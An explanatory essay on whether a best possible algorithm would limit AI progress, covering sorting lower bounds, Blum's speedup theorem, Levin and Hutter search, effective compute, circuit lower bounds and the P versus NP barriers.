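# The limits of algorithmic efficiency and whether a best possible algorithm would bound AI progress

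## What would it mean for an algorithm to be the best possible?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve when developers buy more computing hardware or find methods that get more out of it. Improvement in methods may have a limit. Some mathematical problems have a provably fastest method, which raises the questions of whether building capable AI systems has one too, how far today's methods are from it, and whether AI progress would slow or stop once developers reached it. The answers depend on what "best possible" means, which computer scientists worked out by studying much simpler problems.

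### Problems, algorithms and bounds

In computer science, a problem specifies the possible inputs and the correct output for each. Putting a list of numbers in ascending order is one example. An algorithm is a procedure that solves a problem, and most problems have many algorithms, which give the same answers but use different amounts of computing resources. Comparing them requires a model of computation, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2011), in notes for an introductory course, describes as a list of the operations an algorithm may use and the resources each one takes. The resources an algorithm uses are the sum of those its operations take.

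An upper bound is a number of operations that some known algorithm for a problem never exceeds. A lower bound is a number of operations that every algorithm for the problem must at least reach, including those nobody has invented yet. Lower bounds are much harder to prove, because one good algorithm is enough to establish an upper bound, while a lower bound must hold for infinitely many possible algorithms, and testing the known ones proves nothing about the rest. When the two bounds are equal, the algorithm that gives the upper bound is the best possible. As long as there is a gap, either a better algorithm or a better proof remains to be found, and nobody knows which.

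The resources an algorithm needs grow with the size of the input, usually written n, and theorists care most about how fast they grow. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction* lists running times for n = 1,000 on a machine that performs one operation per nanosecond. An algorithm that needs n operations takes a microsecond, one that needs n² takes a millisecond, and one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10²⁸¹ millennia. For large inputs, such differences in growth outweigh constant factors, so asymptotic analysis ignores those factors and looks only at growth for very large n. Theorists write O(n²) for an upper bound that grows like n², Ω(n²) for a lower bound that grows like n², and Θ(n²) when both hold.

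Constant factors still matter in practice. An algorithm that takes 100n steps is slower than one that takes n² steps on any list shorter than 100 items. "Asymptotically optimal" means only that no other algorithm is faster by more than a constant factor on large inputs. That factor could be 2 or 1,000, and either speedup would be valuable to a company spending a hundred million dollars on a training run.

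The number of steps an algorithm takes also varies among inputs of the same size. Insertion sort, which inserts items into place one by one, needs 999 comparisons for a list of 1,000 items that is already in order and 499,500 in the worst case. Worst-case analysis uses the larger figure, while average-case analysis uses the mean over a stated distribution of inputs. A worst-case lower bound therefore does not rule out that the inputs that occur in practice are easier. This matters for AI because nobody chose ordinary text and images to be as hard as possible to learn from.

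### A complete example: sorting by comparisons

Suppose a sorting algorithm can learn about its items only by comparing two at a time, as with unlabelled weights and a balance. Suppose also that all the items differ, and that we count the comparisons the algorithm makes in the worst case. A list of n items can arrive in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the algorithm must tell them all apart because each needs a different rearrangement. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Therefore 2ᵏ must be at least n!, so k must be at least log₂(n!).

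The argument applies to every comparison algorithm, with no need to examine them individually. *Comparison-based Sorting Algorithms* (Eberl, 2026) gives a formal version of the proof that a computer can check. For large n, the bound is close to n log₂ n − 1.44n.

With five items there are 120 orders. Six comparisons distinguish at most 64 and seven at most 128, so the lower bound is 7. An algorithm reaches it:

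1. Compare two pairs, leaving the fifth item aside. Then compare the larger items of the two pairs. This takes three comparisons and yields a chain a < b < d, plus an item c that is known to be smaller than d.
2. Insert the fifth item, e, into the chain. Compare it with b, the middle item, and then with a or d. That makes five comparisons.
3. Insert c. Since c is smaller than d, it can only belong among the items below d, and there are at most three of those: a, b and perhaps e. Two more comparisons find its place.

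The total is seven. Nobody will ever sort five items with six comparisons in the worst case, on any computer.

Twelve items can be arranged in 479,001,600 orders. This is more than 2²⁸ but less than 2²⁹ (536,870,912), so sorting them takes at least 29 comparisons in the worst case. In the 1960s, Mark Wells showed by exhaustive computer search that the true minimum is 30 (Stober and Weiß, 2022, *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*). The counting argument gives a correct lower bound, but reaching 29 would require each comparison to split the remaining orders almost evenly. After some earlier results, no available comparison does so.

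| Items | Possible orders | Lower bound from counting | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 7 | 7 |
| 11 | 39,916,800 | 26 | 26 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 29 | 30 |
| 13 | 6,227,020,800 | 33 | 34 |
| 16 | about 2.1 × 10¹³ | 45 | 46 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 62 | 62 |

The surplus of possible comparison histories over possible orders does not predict whether a given number of comparisons is enough to sort a list. Seven comparisons are enough for five items with a surplus of about 7 per cent, while 33 are too few for 13 items despite a surplus of 38 per cent. Finding the minimum number of comparisons takes a separate search for each list length. The minimum for 16 items was unknown until Stober and Weiß ran a search on a machine with 768 gigabytes of memory. Their result refuted Donald Knuth's conjecture that 45 comparisons would be enough.

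A better algorithm can also close the gap between the best known method and the lower bound. Cremer (2026), in *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons*, studied the related task of finding the item of a given rank without sorting the rest. The best known method for the seventh smallest of 16 items needed 30 comparisons. Cremer's program found one that needs 28, which matches a known lower bound. For the eighth smallest, the minimum is still only known to be either 28 or 29.

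These gaps are only one or two comparisons. Merge sort, a standard textbook method, exceeds the counting bound by only about n/2 comparisons, which is less than 3 per cent for a million items. Researchers know that comparison sorting has almost no room left for improvement.

### What a lower bound assumes

But programs can sort some lists much faster than this bound would allow. To sort a large set of exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can keep 101 counters, go through the marks once while adding one to the matching counter for each, and then read the counters off in order. It never compares two marks, and its work grows in proportion to n. *Radix Sorting With No Extra Space* (Franceschini, Muthukrishnan and Pătrașcu, 2007) describes a more general method that sorts n whole numbers in linear time, using almost no additional memory, provided each number fits in a machine word of ordinary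 length.

Counting sort does not contradict the theorem, which covers only algorithms that sort by comparing items. It uses the numerical value of a mark as a memory address, which the comparison model does not allow. The proof does not apply to algorithms that can do this, and the lower bounds that do apply are much weaker, such as the n steps needed to read the input. According to *Online Ordinal Problems* (2022), no tight lower bound is known for integer sorting in general, and one is unlikely to be found soon.

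The bound also depends on which resource is counted. When data is on a disk, moving blocks of it into memory can take longer than any other step, so theorists count the transfers. *Undirected Multiple-Unicast Network Coding and Faster External-Memory Integer Sorting* (2026), a preprint, gives a method for sorting integers that beats comparison sorting on this measure too. When memory holds two blocks and the input size is the square of the block size, the saving grows as a power of the logarithm of the block size. The gain is small, but the comparison bound would rule it out if it applied to all sorting algorithms. An algorithm can therefore be called best possible only among algorithms of a stated kind and for a stated resource.

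### From sorting to training

For AI, the problem itself is much less definite. A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them on a large body of text to improve the predictions. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2, its loss on that token is 1 bit, and if it gives 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. The model's loss is the average over many tokens.

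Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, floating-point operations such as an addition or multiplication. The total grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Researchers who train models of many sizes find that loss falls smoothly, but with diminishing returns, as parameters, data and computation increase. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to such measurements, that predicts the loss. Many scaling laws include an irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited model size and data.

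Low loss is a well-defined target, but few people want it for its own sake. They want a system that writes working software or answers medical questions, and no specification lists the correct output for every such request. OpenAI noted that efficiency gains are easier to measure in sorting because the difficulty of the task is clearer. It proposed holding performance constant and measuring how much computation is needed to train a system to that level. Methods that need less have higher training efficiency. In OpenAI's example, training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 3.1 teraflop/s-days, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. By 2019, another design matched its accuracy with 0.069 teraflop/s-days, a 44-fold gain in efficiency.

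Even this figure depends on choices that have no counterpart in sorting. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which reports the same result, notes that the gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) adds that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, and that a higher one would probably have shown faster progress.

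Effective compute combines hardware and methods in one measure by multiplying physical computation by the gain in training efficiency over a reference algorithm. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and then finds a method that reaches the same performance with a quarter of the computation. The same hardware now provides 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. If the laboratory also triples its hardware, effective compute rises to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is twelve times the original amount, or slightly more than one order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten).

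The calculation treats the gain as a single number, but the gain often varies with scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes an experiment from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In LSTM terms, effective compute rose from 6.3 × 10¹⁵ to 7.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a factor of about 124, while physical computation rose by a factor of 30, with no new invention between the two runs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but lists this dependence on scale among the things the concept leaves out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that the gain is undefined until someone picks a performance measure,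 and that different measures can give different gains.

Distillation can get around a lower bound on training computation much as counting sort gets around the sorting bound. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training computation. The 3 per cent excludes the computation used to train BERT. In the extreme case, a program that already contains a finished model's parameters needs no training at all. A lower bound on training computation is therefore meaningful only with a rule about what the learner may have at the start, much as the sorting bound needs a rule about permitted operations.

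### Two kinds of ceiling

On a graph of performance against training computation, each training method traces a rising curve, and better methods have curves further up and to the left. A best possible method would trace a curve that no other could rise above. Different methods might be best at different scales, in which case the limit would combine parts of several curves. The vertical distance from today's curve to that limit is the possible gain in performance with the same computation, and the horizontal distance is the possible reduction in computation for the same performance.

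The best possible algorithm could be the one that needs the least computation to reach a fixed level of performance, or the one that performs best with a fixed amount of computation. The first limit determines how cheap today's abilities could become and who could afford to reproduce them. The second determines how capable the most advanced systems could become on existing hardware. A single improvement can serve either purpose. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* gives the example of a twofold gain in training efficiency, which lets a developer train an equally capable model with half the computation or a more capable one with the full amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates past progress both ways.

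Reducing the cost of a given level of performance need not improve the performance that a fixed budget can achieve. Distillation makes an existing ability much cheaper, but, as Epoch AI points out, it does not let a developer with a fixed budget exceed the abilities of existing models. Performance can also have a limit. If a model's loss is already close to the irreducible level, a thousandfold increase in efficiency would barely lower that loss, but would make the model a thousand times cheaper to train.

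Forecasters who estimate how much room is left mostly hold hardware fixed and ask how much more capability better software could get from it. No proof like the counting argument for sorting supports their figures. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors said that the estimates of the limit came from interviews with various people about possible gains, and called the estimates "especially speculative".

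## Does every problem have a fastest algorithm?

Sorting five items has a proven optimum of seven comparisons, but in 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no optimum. For any program that solves such a problem, a much faster one exists. If building AI systems were a problem of this sort, algorithms could keep improving forever.

### Blum's speedup theorem

Blum wanted results that would hold for any reasonable measure of a program's resource use, and he required only two things of a measure. It must have a value for a program on an input exactly when the program halts on that input, and there must be a mechanical way to check whether that value equals a given number. Running time meets both conditions. So does memory use, provided it is left undefined for runs that never halt.

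The theorem begins with a margin r, which can be any computable function, meaning one that some program can calculate for every input. However fast r grows, there is a computable function f with the following property. For every program P that computes f, another program Q also computes f, and

r(cost of Q on x) ≤ cost of P on x

for all but finitely many inputs x.

If r(m) = m², Q needs at most the square root of the number of steps P needs. Sheffield (2023) gives this version in *asymptotes in asymptotics*. If r(m) = 2ᵐ, Q needs at most the base-2 logarithm of that number, so where P takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some large input, Q takes at most 1,000. Since Q is also a program for f, the theorem applies to it too, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft note in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* that the logarithmic speedup can be repeated as often as one likes. Because f has no fastest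 program, it makes no sense to define the difficulty of f as the number of steps its fastest program takes.

### How the proof works

The proof constructs f so that programs early in a numbered list cannot compute it quickly. Hartmanis and Hopcroft published a simplified version in 1971 that counts memory cells instead of steps. Their proof for r(m) = m² follows.

1. Number all possible programs. Define a fast-growing sequence h by h(1) = 1 and h(n) = h(n − 1)² + 1, which gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, 458,330 and so on.
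2. For each n in turn, look for the lowest-numbered program i below n that nobody has crossed off yet and that halts on input n using fewer than h(n − i) cells.
3. If there is one, set f(n) to its output plus one and cross it off. It now gives a wrong answer for n, so it does not compute f. If there is none, set f(n) to 0.

If program 3 computes f, it must use at least h(n − 3) cells on all but finitely many inputs. If it used fewer on infinitely many inputs, it would eventually be crossed off, because only two programs come before it in the list.

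A program that needs less memory exists because each program can leave the list only once. After some input v, none of programs 1 to 4 will leave it. A new program can therefore store the values of f up to v in a table and skip programs 1 to 4 on larger inputs. Those four have the largest memory allowances, so simulating them takes the most memory. Without them, h(n − 4) cells are enough on large inputs. Since h(n − 3) is greater than the square of h(n − 4), the new program beats program 3 by the required margin. The new program also has a number in the list, so the same reasoning produces a program that beats it.

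In *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework*, Asperti gives a computer-checkable version of the proof and finds that the existence of v is the step that is hard to prove constructively. A search for the input at which a program leaves the list may never end, so v cannot be bounded in advance.

### Why the theorem seldom matters in practice

This gap makes the faster programs useless to a programmer. To write one, she would need to know v, and a program that has stayed on the list for the first million inputs might still leave it at the next. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) describes an alternative. Instead of a table, the faster program can store how many of the first u programs will ever leave the list. That number is between 0 and u, so there are only u + 1 candidates for the right program. All of them are about equally fast, and even the wrong ones give at most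 u wrong answers. But no general method can pick out the right one. Blum proved in 1971 that this difficulty is general. For large enough margins, no procedure can take any program for such a function and return one that is faster by that margin.

A speedup on "all but finitely many inputs" can also be worthless for practical computing, as van Emde Boas remarks, if it begins only for inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The version with a table is fast from the start, but the table can be arbitrarily large. The version with a count is small, but it is slow up to some unknown point. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that, for large margins, no computable limit can hold for both the size of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it fails to be faster.

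Finally, the functions are artificial. Sheffield calls the resulting problem "entirely unnatural", and van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that sets built this way could encode an interesting mathematical theory. Almost all computable yes-or-no functions do have speedup in one topological sense of "almost all", but that sense doesn't depend on whether anyone has a reason to compute them. Hartmanis and Hopcroft also prove that, under any measure of the resources a program uses, many functions have a program that no other beats by more than a fixed margin.

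Blum's theorem has a consequence for how hardware and software relate. Take two computers, one unimaginably fast and the other able to perform one operation every hundred years. Some functions have such large speedups that, for every program on the fast computer, some program on the slow one finishes sooner on all sufficiently large inputs. For these functions, better algorithms can in principle always make up for worse hardware. Nothing known about training AI systems suggests that it resembles these functions. But the theorem does rule out the general argument that AI must have a best algorithm because every problem has one.

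### Linear speedup

A weaker theorem with a similar name applies to every problem. It concerns Turing machines, which are theoretical computers that read and write symbols on tapes, one cell at a time. If a machine with at least two tapes takes T steps on an input of length n, then for any constant c another machine solves the same problem in at most T/c + 2n + 3 steps. With n = 1,000, T = 1,000,000 and c = 10, the new machine needs at most 102,003 steps.

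The speedup comes from packing several old symbols into one new symbol. In the standard construction, each new symbol encodes *m* old ones, and six moves of the new machine reproduce *m* moves of the old one. A tenfold speedup therefore requires *m* to be at least 60. If the old tapes used two symbols, the new machine needs more than 10¹⁸ different symbols, as well as rules for handling them all.

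Unlike Blum's theorem, the linear speedup theorem gives a method for building the faster machine, but the gain is only a constant factor and comes from doing more work in each step. A processor that handles longer words gets a similar benefit. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, calls the theorem "cheating somewhat". The theorem shows that constant factors are meaningful only once we specify what a machine can do in one step.

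### Levin's universal search

For a large class of problems the opposite of Blum's result holds: an asymptotically optimal algorithm exists, and anyone can write it down. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method for problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding two factors of a large number is an example, because one multiplication shows whether a proposed pair is right. The method tries all programs, and gives more time to the shorter ones. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets it out in a form that an ordinary computer could run:

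1. Start with a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Run every program of length l, for each l up to log₂ t bits, for at most t × 2⁻ˡ steps. Each additional bit halves a program's share.
3. Check every answer that comes out, and stop if one is correct.
4. Otherwise double t and go back to step 2.

No program's code is the beginning of another's, so the shares add up to no more than the budget. A round with budget t therefore takes at most t steps. The budget doubles each round, so all the rounds up to a final budget of T take fewer than 2T steps in total.

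Suppose a 10-bit program can solve the problem in 1,024 steps, including the check. Its share is 1/1,024 of the budget, so it finishes in the round with a budget of 1,048,576. The whole search takes fewer than 2,097,152 steps, or about 2,000 times as many as the program needs by itself. In general the overhead is a factor of about 2ˡ, where l is the length of the best program in bits. (Chedid's sequential version adds another factor of two.)

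The user does not need to know the best program, or even that it exists. The overhead does not depend on the input, so it disappears from an asymptotic analysis. If a fast method exists for solving some class of equations whose solutions are easy to check, Levin search is also asymptotically fast for that class. It is at most a constant factor slower than cleverer ways of searching, because any such search is itself a program and gets its own share of the time. Hutter uses this observation to show that the same bound holds between a very crude variant of Levin search and a more refined one.

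The constant factor in Levin search is too large for practical use. A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of text, but its factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. If the program ran in one nanosecond, the search could take around 10²⁸⁴ years. Levin search also applies to training language models, because it is easy to check whether a model reaches a stated loss on a fixed set of texts. But 1,250 characters of training code are 10,000 bits, which makes the factor about 10³⁰¹⁰.

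Shorter programs reduce the overhead exponentially. Chedid recalls that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985 to store the solutions to earlier problems and let new programs refer to them, much as people build on what they already know. If a library of stored solutions allowed a 1,000-bit program to be written in 40 bits, the overhead factor would fall from 10³⁰¹ to about 10¹². Hutter notes that researchers have successfully applied Levin search, used carefully, to some difficult machine learning problems. Those successes depended on a short solution being available, which the theorem does not guarantee.

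Levin search is consistent with Blum's theorem. The bound on Levin search includes the time needed to check answers, and the values of Blum's functions can't be checked quickly. If they could, no program would beat Levin search on them by more than a constant factor, which Blum's theorem rules out.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's own theorem does away with both the quick check and the huge multiplicative factor. He describes a single algorithm, M, that takes a precise specification of a problem and solves it almost as fast as any program with a proof of correctness and speed. Let p be a program that provably meets the specification, and let t(x) be a provable upper limit on its running time for input x. Then

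time of M on x ≤ 5·t(x) + d·s(x) + c,

where s(x) is the time needed to calculate the limit t(x), and d and c are constants that depend on p but not on x. M needs no advance knowledge of p or of the proofs. It runs three processes side by side:

- Process A gets 10 per cent of the computing time. It writes out all possible proofs in some formal system, shortest first. Whenever one establishes that a program meets the specification within a certain time limit, A adds the program to a list.
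- Process B also gets 10 per cent. It calculates the time limits of the listed programs for the actual input and keeps track of the lowest.
- Process C gets the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest limit so far for 1 step, then starts again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever B has found a better program, until one finishes.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Restarting with doubled limits wastes some work, so C may perform up to 4t(x) steps. C gets only 80 per cent of the time, so the total is up to 4t(x)/0.8 = 5t(x).

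Hutter illustrates the theorem with multiplying two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ operations, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes a constant times n²·⁸¹. Nobody knew whether a method existed that would take only a constant times n² log n. If one exists and has the necessary proofs, M already runs within five times that method's time bound on large inputs, even though nobody has discovered the method.

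M keeps the multiplicative factor small by allowing very large additive terms. Hutter's estimate of c is 40 × 2ˡ⁺¹ times a quantity that grows like l², where l is now the length of the proof in bits. If the unstated constant in that quantity is 1, c is about 10³⁰⁹ steps for a 1,000-bit proof. A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. A realistic proof would be far longer than 1,000 bits, and one of 10,000 characters would raise c to about 10²⁴⁰⁹⁴.

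The other constant, d, is 40 times 2 to the power of the combined length of the program and its time limit. It matters little on large inputs if the limit is a simple formula such as 2n³, which takes almost no time to evaluate. Some programs have no such formula, and the only available limit may be the running time itself, found by running the program and counting the steps. M is then optimal only up to a factor of 5 + d, so the enormous multiplicative overhead returns. Chedid proposes a variant of M whose bound has no additive term, but the derivation assumes that the search stops within the time limit of the program it finds. Writing out a proof of l bits requires the budget to exceed 2ˡ, so on inputs that the program could solve sooner, the variant still spends that extra time on the search.

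### What "provably" leaves out

Hutter's theorem is consistent with Blum's because it covers only provable programs. When M computes one of Blum's functions, some other program Q computes it faster, by more than any constant factor. If the formal system could prove Q correct, M would find the proof and run within a constant factor of Q's time on large inputs. So Q is correct, but the system cannot prove it. The system cannot prove M correct either. Hutter credits van Emde Boas with observing that such a proof would also prove the system consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

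The programs in Blum's sequence must keep getting longer as they get faster. Hutter shows that under the restriction to provable programs, a single program can be both nearly the shortest and, up to the factor of 5 and the additive terms, the fastest. It consists of M together with the shortest provably correct program for the problem. A longer program may save a fixed number of steps, possibly a very large one, but it cannot make the running time grow more slowly.

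Requiring a proof rules out few useful methods for matrix multiplication or sorting, since programmers can usually prove that their methods work. The requirement is much more restrictive for AI. Hutter states that the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems, and building a useful assistant is one. Even when developers set a precise target such as low loss, they choose training methods that do well in experiments, without a proof that the methods will succeed on unseen text.

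### The finite case

Blum's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while real computers have limited memory and limited time to run. Under such limits a best program always exists. A machine with one gigabyte of memory, for example, has 8 × 10⁹ bits. A program is a pattern of bits in that memory, so there are at most 2 to the power of 8 × 10⁹ programs, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. If the input size, time limit and scoring rule are fixed, each program has a definite score, because a run that exceeds the time limit counts as a failure. A finite list of scores has a highest one, though several programs may share it.

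Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply this reasoning to a software intelligence explosion, a period of fast AI progress driven by AI improving AI software while hardware stays fixed. They argue that fixed hardware can run only an "incredibly large, yet still technically finite" number of distinct algorithms, which sets a fundamental limit on how intelligent an AI system on that hardware could be. They conclude that as software approaches the limit, its improvement must slow. They also mention the finite speed of signals inside the hardware, which limits how quickly improvements can follow one another but gives little indication of how good the final software could be.

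The existence of the limit is hard to dispute under two conditions. First, intelligence has to be measured by a single score. One program might be the best at mathematics and another the best at translation, so there is a best program overall only after someone has decided how much each ability counts. Second, the hardware has to include everything the system uses. An AI system that stores notes on other computers, or rents more of them, is no longer limited to the programs that fit on the original machine.

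Progress towards a finite limit has to stop eventually, but the rate of improvement might not fall until shortly before then. Eth and Davidson allow that progress might slow well before the limit for other reasons, or that other limits might lie far below it.

The argument doesn't show how high the limit is, and it would be equally valid whether the best program were 1 per cent or a trillion times more efficient than today's. Eth and Davidson call the height a very difficult question. They think the limit lies far above the first AI systems that could automate AI research, mainly because of comparisons with human intelligence and learning. The enormous number of possible programs is not evidence for a high limit either. A vast number of different programs of up to a gigabyte can sort five items by comparing them, but none needs fewer than seven comparisons in the worst case.

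## What limits on computation have been proved?

For fixed hardware and a fixed task, some program is the best, but counting the possible programs doesn't show how good it is. Finding that out requires a lower bound. Computer scientists have proved that a great many very hard problems exist. But for most of the problems people want to solve, the proven lower bounds are far below the computation the best known algorithms use. Researchers used to rely on unproved hypotheses to argue for higher bounds, but in October 2026 AI systems produced algorithms that appear to refute several of the most important ones.

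### More time solves more problems

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which establishes that computers with more time can solve strictly more problems. For example, some problems have an algorithm that takes about n³ steps and none that takes about n². The proof builds such a problem with a diagonal argument:

1. Write a program D whose input is the code of some program P, followed by any amount of padding. Call the total length n.
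2. D runs P on this same input. If P answers yes, D answers no, and if P answers no, D answers yes. If P has not finished by the time D has used n³ steps, D stops and answers no.
3. Suppose that some program P agrees with D on every input and never takes more than 100n² steps. Simulating P costs D more than running P directly, by a factor that grows like log n. With enough padding, n³ steps are still sufficient, so D finishes the simulation and gives the opposite answer to P. This contradicts the supposition.

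The same reasoning shows that some problems take n¹⁰¹ steps and not n¹⁰⁰, and that others take exponential time.

The theorem gives no useful bound for most natural problems, because D's problem is artificial. To extend the bound to another problem, somebody has to show that a fast solution to that problem would also give a fast solution to D's. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein did the equivalent in 1981 for chess on an n × n board. Positions on such boards can encode any computation of exponential length, so deciding who wins takes exponential time. Nobody has found an encoding like this for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. All known algorithms for satisfiability take exponential or nearly exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved that an ordinary computer needs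 more than a linear number of steps.

### Counting gates

Another approach is to count the gates in a Boolean circuit, a network in which each gate combines two bits into one. A program that takes t steps on inputs of length n can be converted into a circuit of roughly t log t gates for that length, so a large lower bound on gates would imply a lower bound on time.

Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost every function needs a very large circuit. With 20 input bits there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a function can give 0 or 1 on each, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions. Describing a gate requires only its operation, one of 16, and the sources of its two inputs. In a circuit of 30,000 gates, this takes fewer than 34 bits per gate, or about 1,012,000 bits in all, so circuits of that size compute fewer than 2¹⁰¹³⁰⁰⁰ functions, less than one in 2³⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the total. In general, a random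 function of n bits almost certainly needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates (*Circuit Depth Reductions*, 2018).

Shannon's argument does not identify any of these hard functions. For specific functions whose values a program can compute or at least check quickly, the proved lower bounds are tiny, and nearly all come from a method called gate elimination. One example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of the n inputs are 1. Fixing one input to a constant makes at least three AND or OR gates redundant, and the remaining circuit computes the XOR of the other inputs, or its opposite. Repeating this until one input is left shows that the original circuit had at least 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates.

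*Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) gives the record lower bounds as about 5n for circuits of this kind and 3.1n for circuits that may use every two-input gate. Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved the second bound, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that a preprint by Om Swostik Mishra and Rahul Santhanam has since raised it to 3.5n. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) cites a bound of 4n, less a logarithmic term, and proves one of about 2.4n for a version of satisfiability. With 20 inputs, 4n is 80 gates, while almost every function needs more than 30,000. Gate elimination is unlikely to raise the bounds much further, since one formal version of it cannot prove any bound above 5n, according to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026).

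A paper that OpenAI published on 24 November 2026 may have ended the long run of linear bounds. The paper is about matrix multiplication, but one step concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list differ. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outsiders, Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that this step implies that general circuits for element distinctness need at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive constant a. This would be the first bound for such a problem to grow faster than the input size.

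OpenAI had not announced this result. The company formalised part of the paper in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but that check does not fully cover the circuit bound. A separate preprint of 4 December, also not peer reviewed, states the bound. Even if the bound is correct, it is far below the exponential sizes that Shannon's argument gives for typical functions, because (log n)ᵃ grows more slowly than any power of n.

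### P versus NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning at most about nᵏ steps on an input of length n, for a fixed k. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because a program can check an assignment by putting it into the formula. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP.

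If P equals NP, then any problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Programs could find a proof of any theorem in time polynomial in the proof's length, find the smallest circuit that agrees with a set of data, and break all public-key encryption. Levin's universal search, which is already known, would solve satisfiable formulas in polynomial time. But the constant factor and the exponent in its running time could both be enormous, so there might be no practical effect.

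If P differs from NP, as most computer scientists expect, then no algorithm solves satisfiability in polynomial time on every input. This would not rule out an algorithm that takes n to the power of log n steps, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000, whereas trying every assignment would mean checking about 10³⁰¹ of them. It would also leave open how hard typical inputs are. Existing programs often solve formulas from chip design with more than a million variables, because those formulas are much easier than the worst case.

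A proof that circuits for satisfiability must grow faster than every polynomial would show that P differs from NP. The element distinctness bound is far from such a proof, but Zamir suggested that it might raise the chance that anyone ever settles the question from 1 to 5 per cent, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026).

### Three barriers to a proof

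Progress has been slow partly because whole families of proof methods cannot settle P versus NP. Researchers have proved three theorems to this effect.

**Relativization** prevents diagonal arguments like the one above from settling whether P equals NP on their own. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers questions of some fixed kind in one step. A proof relativizes if it still works when all programs can use the same oracle. The hierarchy proof does, because D can pass on any query that program P makes. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them differ. A relativizing proof would have to give the same answer with both oracles, so no such proof can settle the question.

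**Natural proofs** are a second family, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in 1994. Many proofs of circuit lower bounds rely on a property that no function with small circuits has. Such a proof is natural if a reasonable share of all functions have the property and a program can test for it in time polynomial in the length of the function's table of values, which has 2ⁿ entries for a function of n bits.

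Such a test would break modern cryptography. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. From any one-way function they can build a family of pseudorandom functions, and a secret key selects one of them. Each function has a small circuit, but nobody without the key can tell its table from a random one in reasonable time. The test for a natural property could, because it would reject every function with a small circuit and accept a noticeable share of random functions. With a long enough key, this attack would be faster than cryptographers believe any attack can be. So if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, no natural proof can show that a problem in NP needs circuits larger than every polynomial. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) presents a natural-proofs barrier that does not depend on an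 unproved assumption.

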